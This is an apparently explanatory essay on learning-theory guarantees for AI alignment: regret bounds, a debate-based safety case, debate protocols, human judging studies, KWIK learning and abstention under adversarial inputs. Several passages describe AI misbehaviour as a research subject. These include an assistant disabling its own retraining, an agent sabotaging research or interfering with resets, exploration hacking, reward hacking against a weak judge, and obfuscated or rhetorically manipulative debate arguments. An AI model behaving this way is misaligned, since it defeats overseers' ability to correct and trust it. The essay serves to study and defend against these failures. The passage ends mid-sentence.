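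Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has a proven $\sqrt T$ regret bound only for convex losses. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't apply. Hedge's regret bound holds without convexity, but Hedge, like halving, is impossible to run over every setting of a large network's weights.

Christiano accepted that he could prove little about neural networks, so he gave a heuristic argument. He argued that when gradient descent fails to find the best network, this should hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano thought this was basically what the regret bound requires. He said the experiments he knew of broadly fit this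 picture, and that contrary results would change his mind.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry that aligned systems will fall behind unaligned ones, but it is much less useful as part of a certificate. It gives no number to replace $\rho k\sqrt T$. The best model that training can find may also make harmful errors, and regret against that model would not include them.

The objective also has to be right, since retraining pushes the system towards whatever the objective rewards. For a pure imitator, the demonstrator's decisions are the right answers by definition. Developers who want a system to do more than a demonstrator could must score its decisions some other way, often with a reward model, a second network that predicts how good an output is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees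 low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a system trained against the reward model can still have high regret.

For example, suppose a reward model scores all replies correctly except those that grant whatever the customer demands, which it wrongly rates highest. If one training example in a thousand is such a reply, the reward model is wrong on only 0.1% of its data. But an assistant that maximises the score will send that kind of reply to everyone. Developers often penalise the system for straying from its earlier behaviour, but the paper proves that similar problems persist with such penalties.

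Fresh data would expose this error if the people who score the new replies notice what is wrong with them. If the source of the scores misses the error too, further training does harm. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker model that acted as a fixed judge. In their baseline, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Christiano warned that low stakes do not remove this danger, because even if every big change had to happen in thousands of small steps, AI systems could still do enormous harm if people did not understand the steps.

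Finally, the developers must be able to keep retraining the assistant. If it finds a way to disable retraining, $k$ rises from 1,000 to the number of remaining messages, and the bound soon becomes worthless. The decision to disable retraining may even count as doing little harm under the formula, because $U_t$ is calculated as if an aligned system acts from the next step on, and an aligned system would turn retraining back on. Christiano's setting therefore excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, and developers need separate evidence that a given system can do neither.

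### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the low-stakes argument to a far more capable system than an email assistant. The system is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman language model that an AI company uses for its own research. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use.

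One copy of the model answers developers' questions and cannot run code. A second copy works as an agent in an offline datacentre. It can use the machines as it likes for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The tasks exclude value judgements, and each would take people 5 to 15 days of work. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

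The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a judge decides who won, and the verdict determines their rewards. A person could not check the whole answer, but may be able to settle the narrow point on which the debate ends. Debates continue on every answer and action during deployment, and the developers retrain the model every $k$ steps.

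The agent earns reward for answers that survive criticism, so it is not a pure imitator. An error is an incorrect answer, even if a person would have given the same one. The scheme does use imitation elsewhere, with a model that simulates the human judges' verdicts to save human effort. The safety case requires a limit on how far that model systematically departs from those verdicts.

Buhl and colleagues divide the argument into four claims:

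1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by switching to a different policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes errors in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Online training prevents the error rate from rising above $\varepsilon$, a somewhat higher figure, during deployment.
4. An agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

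The third and fourth claims use Christiano's bound. In a footnote, the group suggests a total regret of order $\rho k \sqrt T + \rho\varepsilon' T$. The first term is the regret from adapting to new situations, and the second is the regret from errors that remain even when training has succeeded. With the same figures as before and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, the second term is 10 million, a hundredth of the first. But the second term grows in proportion to $T$, so no amount of retraining brings the guaranteed average loss per decision below $\rho\varepsilon'$, or 0.1.

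The main version of the argument counts bad actions instead. Sabotage is supposed to take at least $Z$ of them, and the error rate is supposed to make that many unlikely in a single run. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $Z$ is 100. The average run then contains 10 errors. If errors were independent, a run with 100 would practically never happen. However, an agent that makes no errors in nine runs and 100 in the tenth has the same error rate. UK AISI's alignment team raises this problem in its 2025 research agenda, writing that learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they fall.

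Two safeguards are meant to make sabotage harder. Resetting the datacentre should stop the agent from spreading a plan over many runs. A separately trained checker debates the finished paper $n$ times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five would be 1 in 100,000. But a paper that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge could pass all five. According to the sketch, developers may also need evidence that the agent won't disable online training, and the agent might interfere with the resets.

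Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes condition will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems, in careful conditions, can do alignment research that makes later ones safe. This makes the fourth claim somewhat harder to defend, because people may rely on that research when they decide whether to deploy something much more dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no agent is attempting sabotage. An online summary with the same title adds that an assessment can fail even when each piece of evidence is correct, if researchers misjudge how the pieces are correlated. A limit on false papers would not prevent this kind of failure.

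*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who stay honest and follow the rules can still reveal undesirable information through the transcript.

### Reaching the equilibrium

The first claim could fail if a debater deliberately avoids a strong strategy, such as a good counterargument, so that training never reinforces it. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports evidence that it is a possible failure mode in sufficiently capable language models. A proven regret bound would limit how much reward a learner could pass up this way. Neural networks have no such bound, so Buhl and colleagues ask for an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards.

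They say nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust one. Among other ideas, they suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater had been avoiding its best strategies, a stronger opponent should start to beat it, so a steady reward would be some evidence that it had not.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Debate can also reward dishonesty through obfuscated arguments, in which a debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps and neither side can feasibly find the faulty one. The safety case relied on a forthcoming solution, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) later set it out. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability, and the prover must identify one that is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, the estimator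 wins.

The protocol can establish a true claim only if the prover has a stable argument for it, one that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities would not overturn. If every argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier draft's definition of stability.

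The guarantee against dishonest provers held only on average over a distribution of questions, which is little help if an adversary picks the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a guarantee for each question. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and a debater, Alice, lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrongly listed. Her opponent, Bob, can check one of the 66 at random and has a better than one-in-four chance of finding a wrongly listed paper. If she had listed only 50, a single wrongly listed paper would be enough to overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

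Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $s$, which is 4 for a two-thirds majority. If the debate goes down through $d$ levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/s^d$. With five levels that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. An exhaustive check would cover $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, final subclaims. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgement and assumes nothing about its structure. These results still assume that human judges get the final subclaims right.

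### Whether people judge debates well

The number of human judgements needed looks manageable, because *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex questions. Making those judgements accurate is harder. Random errors should average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit consistent ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not improve it. The gain is encouraging, but with an average accuracy of 57.6%, most people could still be wrong on many questions, and training would reward the wrong answer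 on those questions.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether rhetoric could produce such errors. Its 369 participants read AI-written debates about detective stories and named the culprit. Tricks such as needless jargon, extra length and fallacious reasoning moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the right person. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. However, training a debater to win would also select for tricks that work.

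Simulated judges also make errors. In one of Carro and colleagues' settings, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Debate did help with the mathematics problems on which Kenton and colleagues had seen reward hacking. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued. In preliminary runs with no length limit, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

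## KWIK learning: predicting only when certain

If a single error can do real harm, a company may prefer an assistant that makes no errors and hands any message it is unsure about to the employee. KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is the theory of such systems. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined it in *Knows What It Knows*.

An adversary first picks a target function $h^*$ from the hypothesis class. Here the target is the demonstrator's decision for each possible input. The adversary then picks the inputs one at a time. For each input $x$, the learner either predicts a value $\hat y$ or abstains. If it abstains, it observes the target's value, perhaps with noise. If it predicts, it gets no feedback. A KWIK learner has to meet two conditions on every sequence of inputs:

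- With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction it makes is accurate, meaning that $|\hat y - h^*(x)| \le \varepsilon$.
- It abstains at most $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$ times.

One inaccurate prediction counts as a failure of the whole run, so δ limits the chance of any inaccurate prediction, however long the run lasts. For yes-or-no decisions without noise, ε and δ can both be zero, so the learner is never wrong. If the target is the probability that the employee approves a request, ε = 0.05 allows each prediction to be off by up to five percentage points. In the office, an abstention sends the message to the employee, so every abstention is also a query.

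Li and colleagues developed KWIK for learners whose own choices determine what they see. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a road network without knowing what each road costs. Its first route costs 13. A plausible formula that fits the costs seen so far predicts 14 for each of the other two routes, so an agent that trusts the formula stays on the first route forever, although one of the others costs only 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from those it has already observed. The cost of the 12-cost route doesn't follow from them, so the agent tries that route and learns its cost. An imitator that learns only from queries can get stuck in the same way as the first agent, because when it is confident but wrong, it doesn't query and so gets no data that would correct it.

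### Acting only on unanimity

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues give the enumeration algorithm:

1. Compute what every surviving candidate model would do with the message.
2. If they all agree, do that.
3. If any two disagree, abstain, observe the employee's decision, and delete every candidate that differs from it.

Under realizability, the true candidate is never eliminated, so a unanimous prediction is always right. The learner abstains when the remaining candidates disagree, and each abstention eliminates at least one of them, so a class of $N$ candidates leads to at most $N-1$ abstentions. For 1,024 candidates, the bound is 1,023 abstentions, compared with ten mistakes for halving. The bound is larger because a disagreement may eliminate only one candidate.

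The learner may have to abstain all 1,023 times if each candidate approves refunds for a different one of 1,024 customers. The adversary has the customers write in one at a time, and the employee refuses the first 1,023. Each new customer could be the one whose refund the employee would approve, so the learner must abstain, and each answer eliminates only one candidate. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, use a class of this kind to show how far abstentions can outnumber mistakes. If customer numbers are $n$ bits long, a majority vote makes at most one mistake, while a KWIK learner may abstain $2^n-1$ times, or more than a billion times for 30 bits.

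That class is artificial, but some ordinary ones behave just as badly. Suppose the employee approves a refund only if the request meets every condition on a private list, drawn from 40 possible conditions such as "receipt attached" or "bought within 30 days". A learner that refuses whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes. When it first wrongly refuses a request, it learns that none of the conditions the request failed are on the list, and each later mistake rules out at least one more.

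About 138 billion possible requests meet exactly 20 of the 40 conditions. For each of them, there is a possible list, containing only its 20 conditions, under which the employee would approve that request and refuse all the others in this group. This is the customer problem again, with requests in place of customers, and a KWIK learner may have to abstain on every one. For $n$ conditions, Li and colleagues state the gap as $n+1$ mistakes against a number of abstentions that grows at least as fast as $2^{n/2}$.

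Any KWIK bound for noise-free decisions does convert to a mistake bound. If a KWIK learner guesses wherever it would have abstained, and learns the right answer after each guess, it makes at most $B$ mistakes.

### Where the number of abstentions is small

KWIK learning works well when a few answers determine the rest. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. With 30 regulars, more than a billion different groups could turn up. But there are only 870 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm can predict fights without error while abstaining at most 869 times.

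The simplest case with noise is a biased coin. Suppose the employee approves one kind of request with a fixed but unknown probability. The learner abstains on the first $m$ requests and from then on predicts the share that the employee approved. It is enough to take

$$m = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

which is 738 for ε = δ = 0.05 and about 18,400 for ε = 0.01 with the same δ. If messages fall into 50 kinds, each with its own probability, the learner can run 50 copies of this procedure and require each copy to fail with probability at most δ/50. With ε and δ at 0.05 again, each copy needs about 1,520 answers, or 76,000 in all.

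For linear functions, the target is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. For example, the employee might calculate a goodwill payment from the order's price, its delay in days and so on. Without noise, the learner abstains at most $d$ times, or ten times for ten features, because it can calculate the answer for any input that is a linear combination of earlier ones. With noise, Li and colleagues report a bound of order $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, which is ten million for ten features and ε = 0.1, before constants and logarithmic factors.

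Li and colleagues also show how to combine KWIK learners for simple classes into learners for more complex ones. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a KWIK learner for any finite list of candidates that predict probabilities.

### Exchanging mistakes for abstentions

Most of the abstentions in KWIK learning's worst case come from the requirement that the learner make no mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues studied a learner that may make up to $k$ mistakes and always finds out the right answer. For $k=1$ and 1,024 candidates, their learner follows the majority if fewer than 32 (the square root of 1,024) of the surviving candidates dissent, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 candidates, so the learner abstains at most 32 times before its first mistake. After a mistake, only the dissenters survive, and there are fewer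 than 32 of them. The learner then predicts only when they are unanimous, which adds at most 30 abstentions. Allowing a single mistake therefore reduces the worst case from 1,023 abstentions to about 60.

In general the rule needs at most $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with only one egg has to try the floors in order from the bottom, but someone with a second egg can skip some. Each permitted mistake corresponds to an extra egg beyond the first.

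Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact optimum for deterministic learners. They extended the Littlestone dimension to trees in which the adversary also plans for abstentions. For a class of $N$ thresholds and at most $k$ mistakes, the number of mistakes and abstentions combined is the largest $t$ for which

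$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i}\le N .$$

The sum counts the ways in which up to $k+1$ wrong guesses could fall among $t$ rounds, and the adversary needs a different candidate to fit each of them. No class of $N$ candidates is worse than thresholds in this respect. For 1,024 candidates the formula gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes and abstentions combined, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
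| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 |

Halving also has a worst case of ten, but all ten may be mistakes. The optimal learner can cap its mistakes at five without increasing the total, in effect replacing half of halving's mistakes with questions.

The best row depends on how much abstentions and mistakes cost. If an abstention costs one euro of the employee's time, a learner allowed one mistake costs at most 43 euros plus the cost of that mistake, and a learner allowed none costs at most 1,023 euros. The zero-mistake guarantee is therefore cheaper only if a mistake can cost more than 980 euros. It isn't worth it for refunds of 40 euros, but it could be for transfers from the company's main account.

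These algorithms keep track of every candidate, which is impossible for large classes. The 40 possible conditions, for example, allow about a trillion different lists. Sayedi and colleagues give a fast method for this class. The learner records which conditions it knows are on or off the list. If a request fails a condition known to be on the list, the learner refuses. If every condition it fails is known to be off the list, the learner approves. Otherwise, if the request fails exactly one undecided condition, the learner abstains, and the answer settles that condition. If it fails two or more, the learner guesses "refuse", and if that is wrong, none of those conditions is on the list. Each mistake settles at least two conditions, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions total at most 40. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner abstains about a trillion times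 in the worst case. An adversary can start with a request that meets none of the conditions and work up to requests that meet all but one, so that each refusal rules out only one more list.

A learner can't always trade mistakes for a limited number of abstentions. Suppose the employee refuses every customer except at most three favoured ones, and any number of customers may write in. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a learner may have to abstain without end if it is allowed only two mistakes, but never has to abstain if it is allowed three.

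### Inductive ambiguity identification

AI safety researchers became interested in KWIK learning because its guarantees cover every prediction. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. They wanted guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after some period, and cited KWIK learning as a precedent. The first problem on their list was inductive ambiguity identification, which means getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle how to treat a new case, and to ask a person only then.

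They illustrate it with a parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learns to recognise good weather. An email archive could cause the same problem if every refund request the employee refused happened to be both late and large. An imitator that considers both "refuse late requests" and "refuse large requests" will abstain on the first request that is late but small, and the employee's answer to that request will eliminate one of the two rules.

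Taylor and colleagues thought the guarantees of other methods for spotting ambiguity were too weak. Guarantees for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask about, mostly assumed either a very simple hypothesis class or test cases from a known, fixed distribution. The distribution changes if the other side starts disguising its tanks once the classifier is in use. Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers, can ensure that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time, but this is not enough where a single error could be very harmful.

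*Reliable prediction* applies the idea to imitation. The system would predict a person's answers where it can do so reliably, and collect more training data where it can't. The article lists KWIK learning among the candidate methods and notes that active learners may ask people "weird" questions. A KWIK learner has less room to do this because it can ask only about inputs it receives.

In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk MIRI published in 2017, Jessica Taylor explained that a KWIK learner can succeed with high probability if the class is a small finite set or a linear class with few dimensions. She said the main obstacles to going further are that the method works only for such simple classes and assumes realizability.

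Requiring unanimity exposes an ambiguity only if the class contains candidates that resolve it differently. If every candidate judged tanks by the brightness of the picture, they would agree and be wrong. A richer class makes this less likely but increases the number of abstentions. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the enumeration bound is $2^{16\text{ billion}}-1$ abstentions, so the theorem allows an imitator that never makes a decision of its own.

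### When no candidate is exactly right

Li and colleagues' definition limits the number of abstentions even if the target lies outside the class, but in that case it no longer requires accurate predictions. A KWIK learner whose class omits the target therefore stops abstaining once it reaches the limit, if not before, and may then make any number of errors.

A single mistake by the demonstrator is enough to cause this. Suppose the employee's real rule is to approve refunds of up to 40 euros, but the employee mistakenly refuses a 25-euro request on which the assistant had abstained. The enumeration algorithm deletes every cutoff of 25 euros or more. All the surviving candidates refuse requests between 25 and 40 euros, so the assistant refuses them too. It never asks about them again, and it gets no feedback on its predictions, so it never discovers the error. If it saw the right answer after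 every decision, as in Sayedi and colleagues' version, the next such request would eliminate all the remaining candidates, revealing that the class was wrong. The employee could also expose the error by occasionally auditing decisions, including those the assistant is certain about.

A better algorithm can't restore the original guarantee. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if the demonstrator may depart from the best candidate on up to $l$ inputs, a learner allowed fewer than $l$ mistakes may have to abstain infinitely many times, even if the class contains just one candidate. Any new message might be one of the exceptions, and the learner can't tell which ones are from earlier messages. So if the employee may depart from the rule even once, at an unpredictable point, no learner can guarantee both zero mistakes and a finite number of abstentions.

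A learner that is allowed more mistakes can still have a finite limit. For $k \ge l$, Zhang and Chaudhuri bound the total number of mistakes and abstentions by $e(k+1)N^{1/(k+1-l)}$, where $e \approx 2.718$. With $N = 1{,}024$ candidates and $l = 5$ slips, the bound is about 16,700 if the learner may make $k = 5$ mistakes, 609 for six and 95 for ten.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the definition in another way. Their learner is "agnostic" in that it does not assume realizability, so even the best candidate may have some error. A small change to the enumeration algorithm shows how this can work when there is no noise. Suppose an employee sets goodwill payments, and one of 1,024 candidates always comes within 5 euros of the employee's figure. The learner keeps every candidate that has been within 5 euros of all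 the answers so far. If the remaining candidates' figures for a new case span at most 10 euros, the learner predicts the midpoint, which is within 5 euros of the best candidate's figure and therefore within 10 of the employee's. If the figures span more than 10 euros, the learner abstains and sees the employee's answer. Either the highest or the lowest figure must be more than 5 euros from that answer, so the learner eliminates at least one candidate. It still abstains at most 1,023 times, but its guaranteed error bound is 10 euros, twice the best candidate's.

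This version requires the developers to know the 5-euro margin in advance, and the best candidate has to stay within it in every case. That rules out an employee who is usually predictable but occasionally far more generous. The relaxation also does not help with yes-or-no decisions, where a candidate is either right or wrong.

Szita and Szepesvári were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and may first build a model of its environment. They found that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner for the model still yields an efficient reinforcement learner, which preserves the main use Li and colleagues intended. But learning can be substantially slower than under the standard definition, even in simple problems.

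*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) bounds regret instead of limiting the number of wrong predictions. It assigns a loss to each abstention and each mistake. KWIK learning corresponds to an infinite loss for mistakes, if the learner sees the right answer every round. With finite losses, the guarantee doesn't require realizability, but it again applies only to a total, so any individual decision could be wrong.

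Taylor's talk proposed a Bayesian "grain of truth" assumption as an alternative to realizability. The learner's prior probability distribution $Q$ over possible rules may differ from the true distribution $P$, but $Q(f)\ge P(f)/k$ must hold for every rule $f$, so nothing can be more than $k$ times as likely as the learner believes. If $k$ is 1,000 and the learner puts the chance of a disastrous reply at one in a million, the true chance is at most one in a thousand. Taylor reported promising but incomplete results for this approach in online supervised learning, where the learner sees the right answers as it goes along.

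KWIK learning can require many abstentions, largely because an adversary can send strange inputs that no ordinary customer would. Heinzler's *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) and work by Yu and Blanchard let the learner abstain without penalty on inputs that an adversary has injected into an otherwise random stream. Heinzler also analyses thresholds when the answers contain random noise. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies the tradeoff between mistakes and abstentions in streams with injected inputs.

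## Abstaining on inputs unlike those learned from

If ordinary requests are independent draws from one distribution, a learner can often decide nearly all of them and hand over only the strange ones.

### Risk, coverage and disagreement

Selective classification is the study of systems that may decline to classify an input. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), whose work Heinzler sets out, described such a system by two numbers. Its coverage is the probability that it decides a random input, and its risk is its error rate on the inputs it decides. If $r(x)$ is 1 when the system decides $x$ and 0 when it abstains, $f$ is its classifier and $f^*$ is the demonstrator's rule, then

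$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb E[r(X)], \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\mathbb E\big[r(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\ne f^*(X)\}\big]}{\mathbb E[r(X)]}.$$

An assistant that decides 90% of refund requests and wrongly decides 0.9% of all requests has a coverage of 90% and a risk of 1%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage a system can have at zero risk. Under realizability, the best rule is the one used by KWIK learning's enumeration algorithm, which decides only when all the candidates that fit the record agree. The inputs on which those candidates differ form the disagreement region. On random inputs, a system using this rule can abstain far less often than in KWIK learning's worst case.

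When the rule is a threshold on the share of the order price, the disagreement region is the gap between the largest share approved so far and the smallest refused. Request number $i$ lands in the gap only if, among the first $i$ requests, it is the largest that the employee would approve or the smallest that the employee would refuse. This has probability at most $2/i$, so the learner abstains on average at most about 20 times in 10,000 requests. An adversary that always chose the midpoint of the gap would make it abstain on all 10,000.

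The rule works badly for some other simple classes. If the employee approves only shares within a narrow band, and nobody has yet asked for a share in that band, any new share might lie in it, so the learner has to abstain. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with the star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for some candidate $h_0$, each input in the set has a rival candidate that disagrees with $h_0$ on that input and on no other in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds, 1,023 for the class that favours one of 1,024 customers, and infinite for bands. A learner that never errs can keep its abstentions sublinear in the number of rounds $T$ under every distribution only if the star number $s$ is finite, in which case it can keep them to at most about $s\log T$.

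A learner that is allowed one mistake does much better with bands. It refuses any share that lies between two neighbouring refused shares. If this is ever a mistake, the learner learns where the band is, and only the band's two edges remain in doubt.

### A batch of arbitrary inputs

Those abstention counts assume that new requests resemble the old ones. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption for requests that arrive in a batch. Their learner trains a model $h$ on $n$ ordinary requests and the employee's decisions on them. An adversary who knows $h$, the training data and the employee's rule then submits $n$ new requests of any kind. The learner sees the whole batch, without answers, before it chooses which to reject.

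The learner needs to see the batch because the adversary can exploit a single error by repeating it. If $h$ wrongly approves one strange request, the adversary can submit 10,000 copies. A rejection rule fixed in advance would let all of them through, but a learner that sees the whole batch can see the copies.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ to fit the employee's decisions.
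2. Look for a candidate that agrees with $h$ on all the training requests but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, not counting requests already rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every request on which it disagrees with $h$, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and let $h$ decide the remaining requests.

Each pass rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ passes. When the algorithm stops, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, because otherwise the true model of the employee would be a candidate of the kind that step 2 looks for. Rejectron also never rejects a training request, so it is unlikely to reject many fresh requests from the same distribution.

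For a class of VC dimension $d$, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of ordinary requests that it rejects are both at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For thresholds, with $n = 10{,}000$ and δ = 0.05, this is 5.4%, or about 540 errors in the batch. With $d=10$ it is 17%, and a million requests would bring that down to 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can beat a rate of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas the usual rate without an adversary is about $d/n$.

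The theorem limits how often the learner rejects ordinary requests. It does not limit how much of the actual batch the learner rejects. If every request in the batch is strange, rejecting all of them may be the right response.

A company could use this method overnight, on refunds requested during the day but not yet paid. It would need a trustworthy archive and an employee whose rule does not change. One of the candidates would also have to match that rule exactly or closely. If the best candidate is wrong on a fraction η of requests, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$, so a best candidate that is wrong 1% of the time could mean a rate of around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where uneven rejection would itself do harm. For example, the assistant might never handle requests written in a language that is rare in the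 archive.

### Inserting inputs into a stream

An assistant that replies as mail arrives cannot wait for a batch. Goel and colleagues therefore study a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary may insert any number of others. The adversary first fixes the distribution of ordinary inputs and a demonstrator from the hypothesis class. Each round then goes like this:

1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input, without seeing the ordinary one that would otherwise arrive.
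2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and predicts or abstains.
3. The learner sees the demonstrator's decision.

Write $c_t = 1$ if the adversary inserted input $t$ and $c_t=0$ if it is ordinary, and let $\bot$ stand for abstaining. The learner's performance consists of two counts:

$$\text{misclassification error} = \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbf 1\{\hat y_t \ne \bot,\ \hat y_t\neq y_t\}, \qquad \text{abstention error} = \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbf 1\{c_t=0,\ \hat y_t=\bot\}.$$

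Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but abstentions count only on inputs the adversary did not insert. The learner can count its wrong predictions but can never compute its abstention error, because nobody reveals which inputs the adversary inserted.

For thresholds, the unanimity rule still works. Inserted requests come with correct answers, so they can only shrink the gap, and the learner still wrongly abstains at most about 20 times in 10,000 rounds. For classes with a large star number, the learner has to risk some mistakes, and Goel and colleagues use shattering probabilities to decide when to take that risk.

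A set of candidates shatters $k$ inputs if it contains a candidate for each of the $2^k$ ways of answering them. The shattering probability $\rho_k(V)$ is the chance that the surviving candidates $V$ shatter $k$ fresh ordinary inputs. For $k=1$, it is the chance that a fresh ordinary input falls in the disagreement region. To calculate these probabilities, the learner must know the distribution of ordinary inputs. In Heinzler's corrected version, the algorithm has these steps:

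1. Start at level $k=d$, the VC dimension of the class.
2. When a request arrives, split $V$ into the candidates that would approve it and those that would refuse it, and calculate $\rho_k$ for each group.
3. If both values are at least $0.6\,\rho_k(V)$, abstain.
4. Otherwise, follow the group with the larger value.
5. When the answer arrives, delete the candidates that disagree with it. If $\rho_k(V)$ is now at most $T^{-k}$, go down one level.
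6. At level 0, predict only when the surviving candidates are unanimous.

For thresholds, with ordinary requests uniform between 0 and 1, $\rho_1$ is the width of the undecided gap. A request inside the gap splits it into two pieces. They can't both be at least 60% of the gap, so the learner predicts the label that would leave the wider piece. If it is wrong, the narrower piece remains, and the gap has shrunk by at least half. After 20 such mistakes the gap is narrower than a millionth. In a stream of a million messages, the learner then abstains whenever a request lands in the gap. The adversary can keep sending requests there, but an ordinary request has less than one chance in a million of landing there.

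For larger classes, each mistake reduces $\rho_k$ to less than 60% of its previous value, and the level ends once $\rho_k$ falls to $T^{-k}$. With a million rounds, this allows at most 28 mistakes at level 1 and about $27k$ at level $k$, for a total of about 1,500 when $d = 10$. In general, the total is of order $d^2\log T$.

Wrongful abstentions are rare for a different reason. When the learner abstains, the two groups' shattering probabilities add up to at least $1.2\,\rho_k(V)$. The excess over $\rho_k(V)$ can only come from sets of $k$ inputs that both groups shatter. Any such set, together with the current request, makes $k+1$ inputs that $V$ shatters. For an ordinary request this has an average probability of $\rho_{k+1}(V)$, so by Markov's inequality the chance of abstaining is at most

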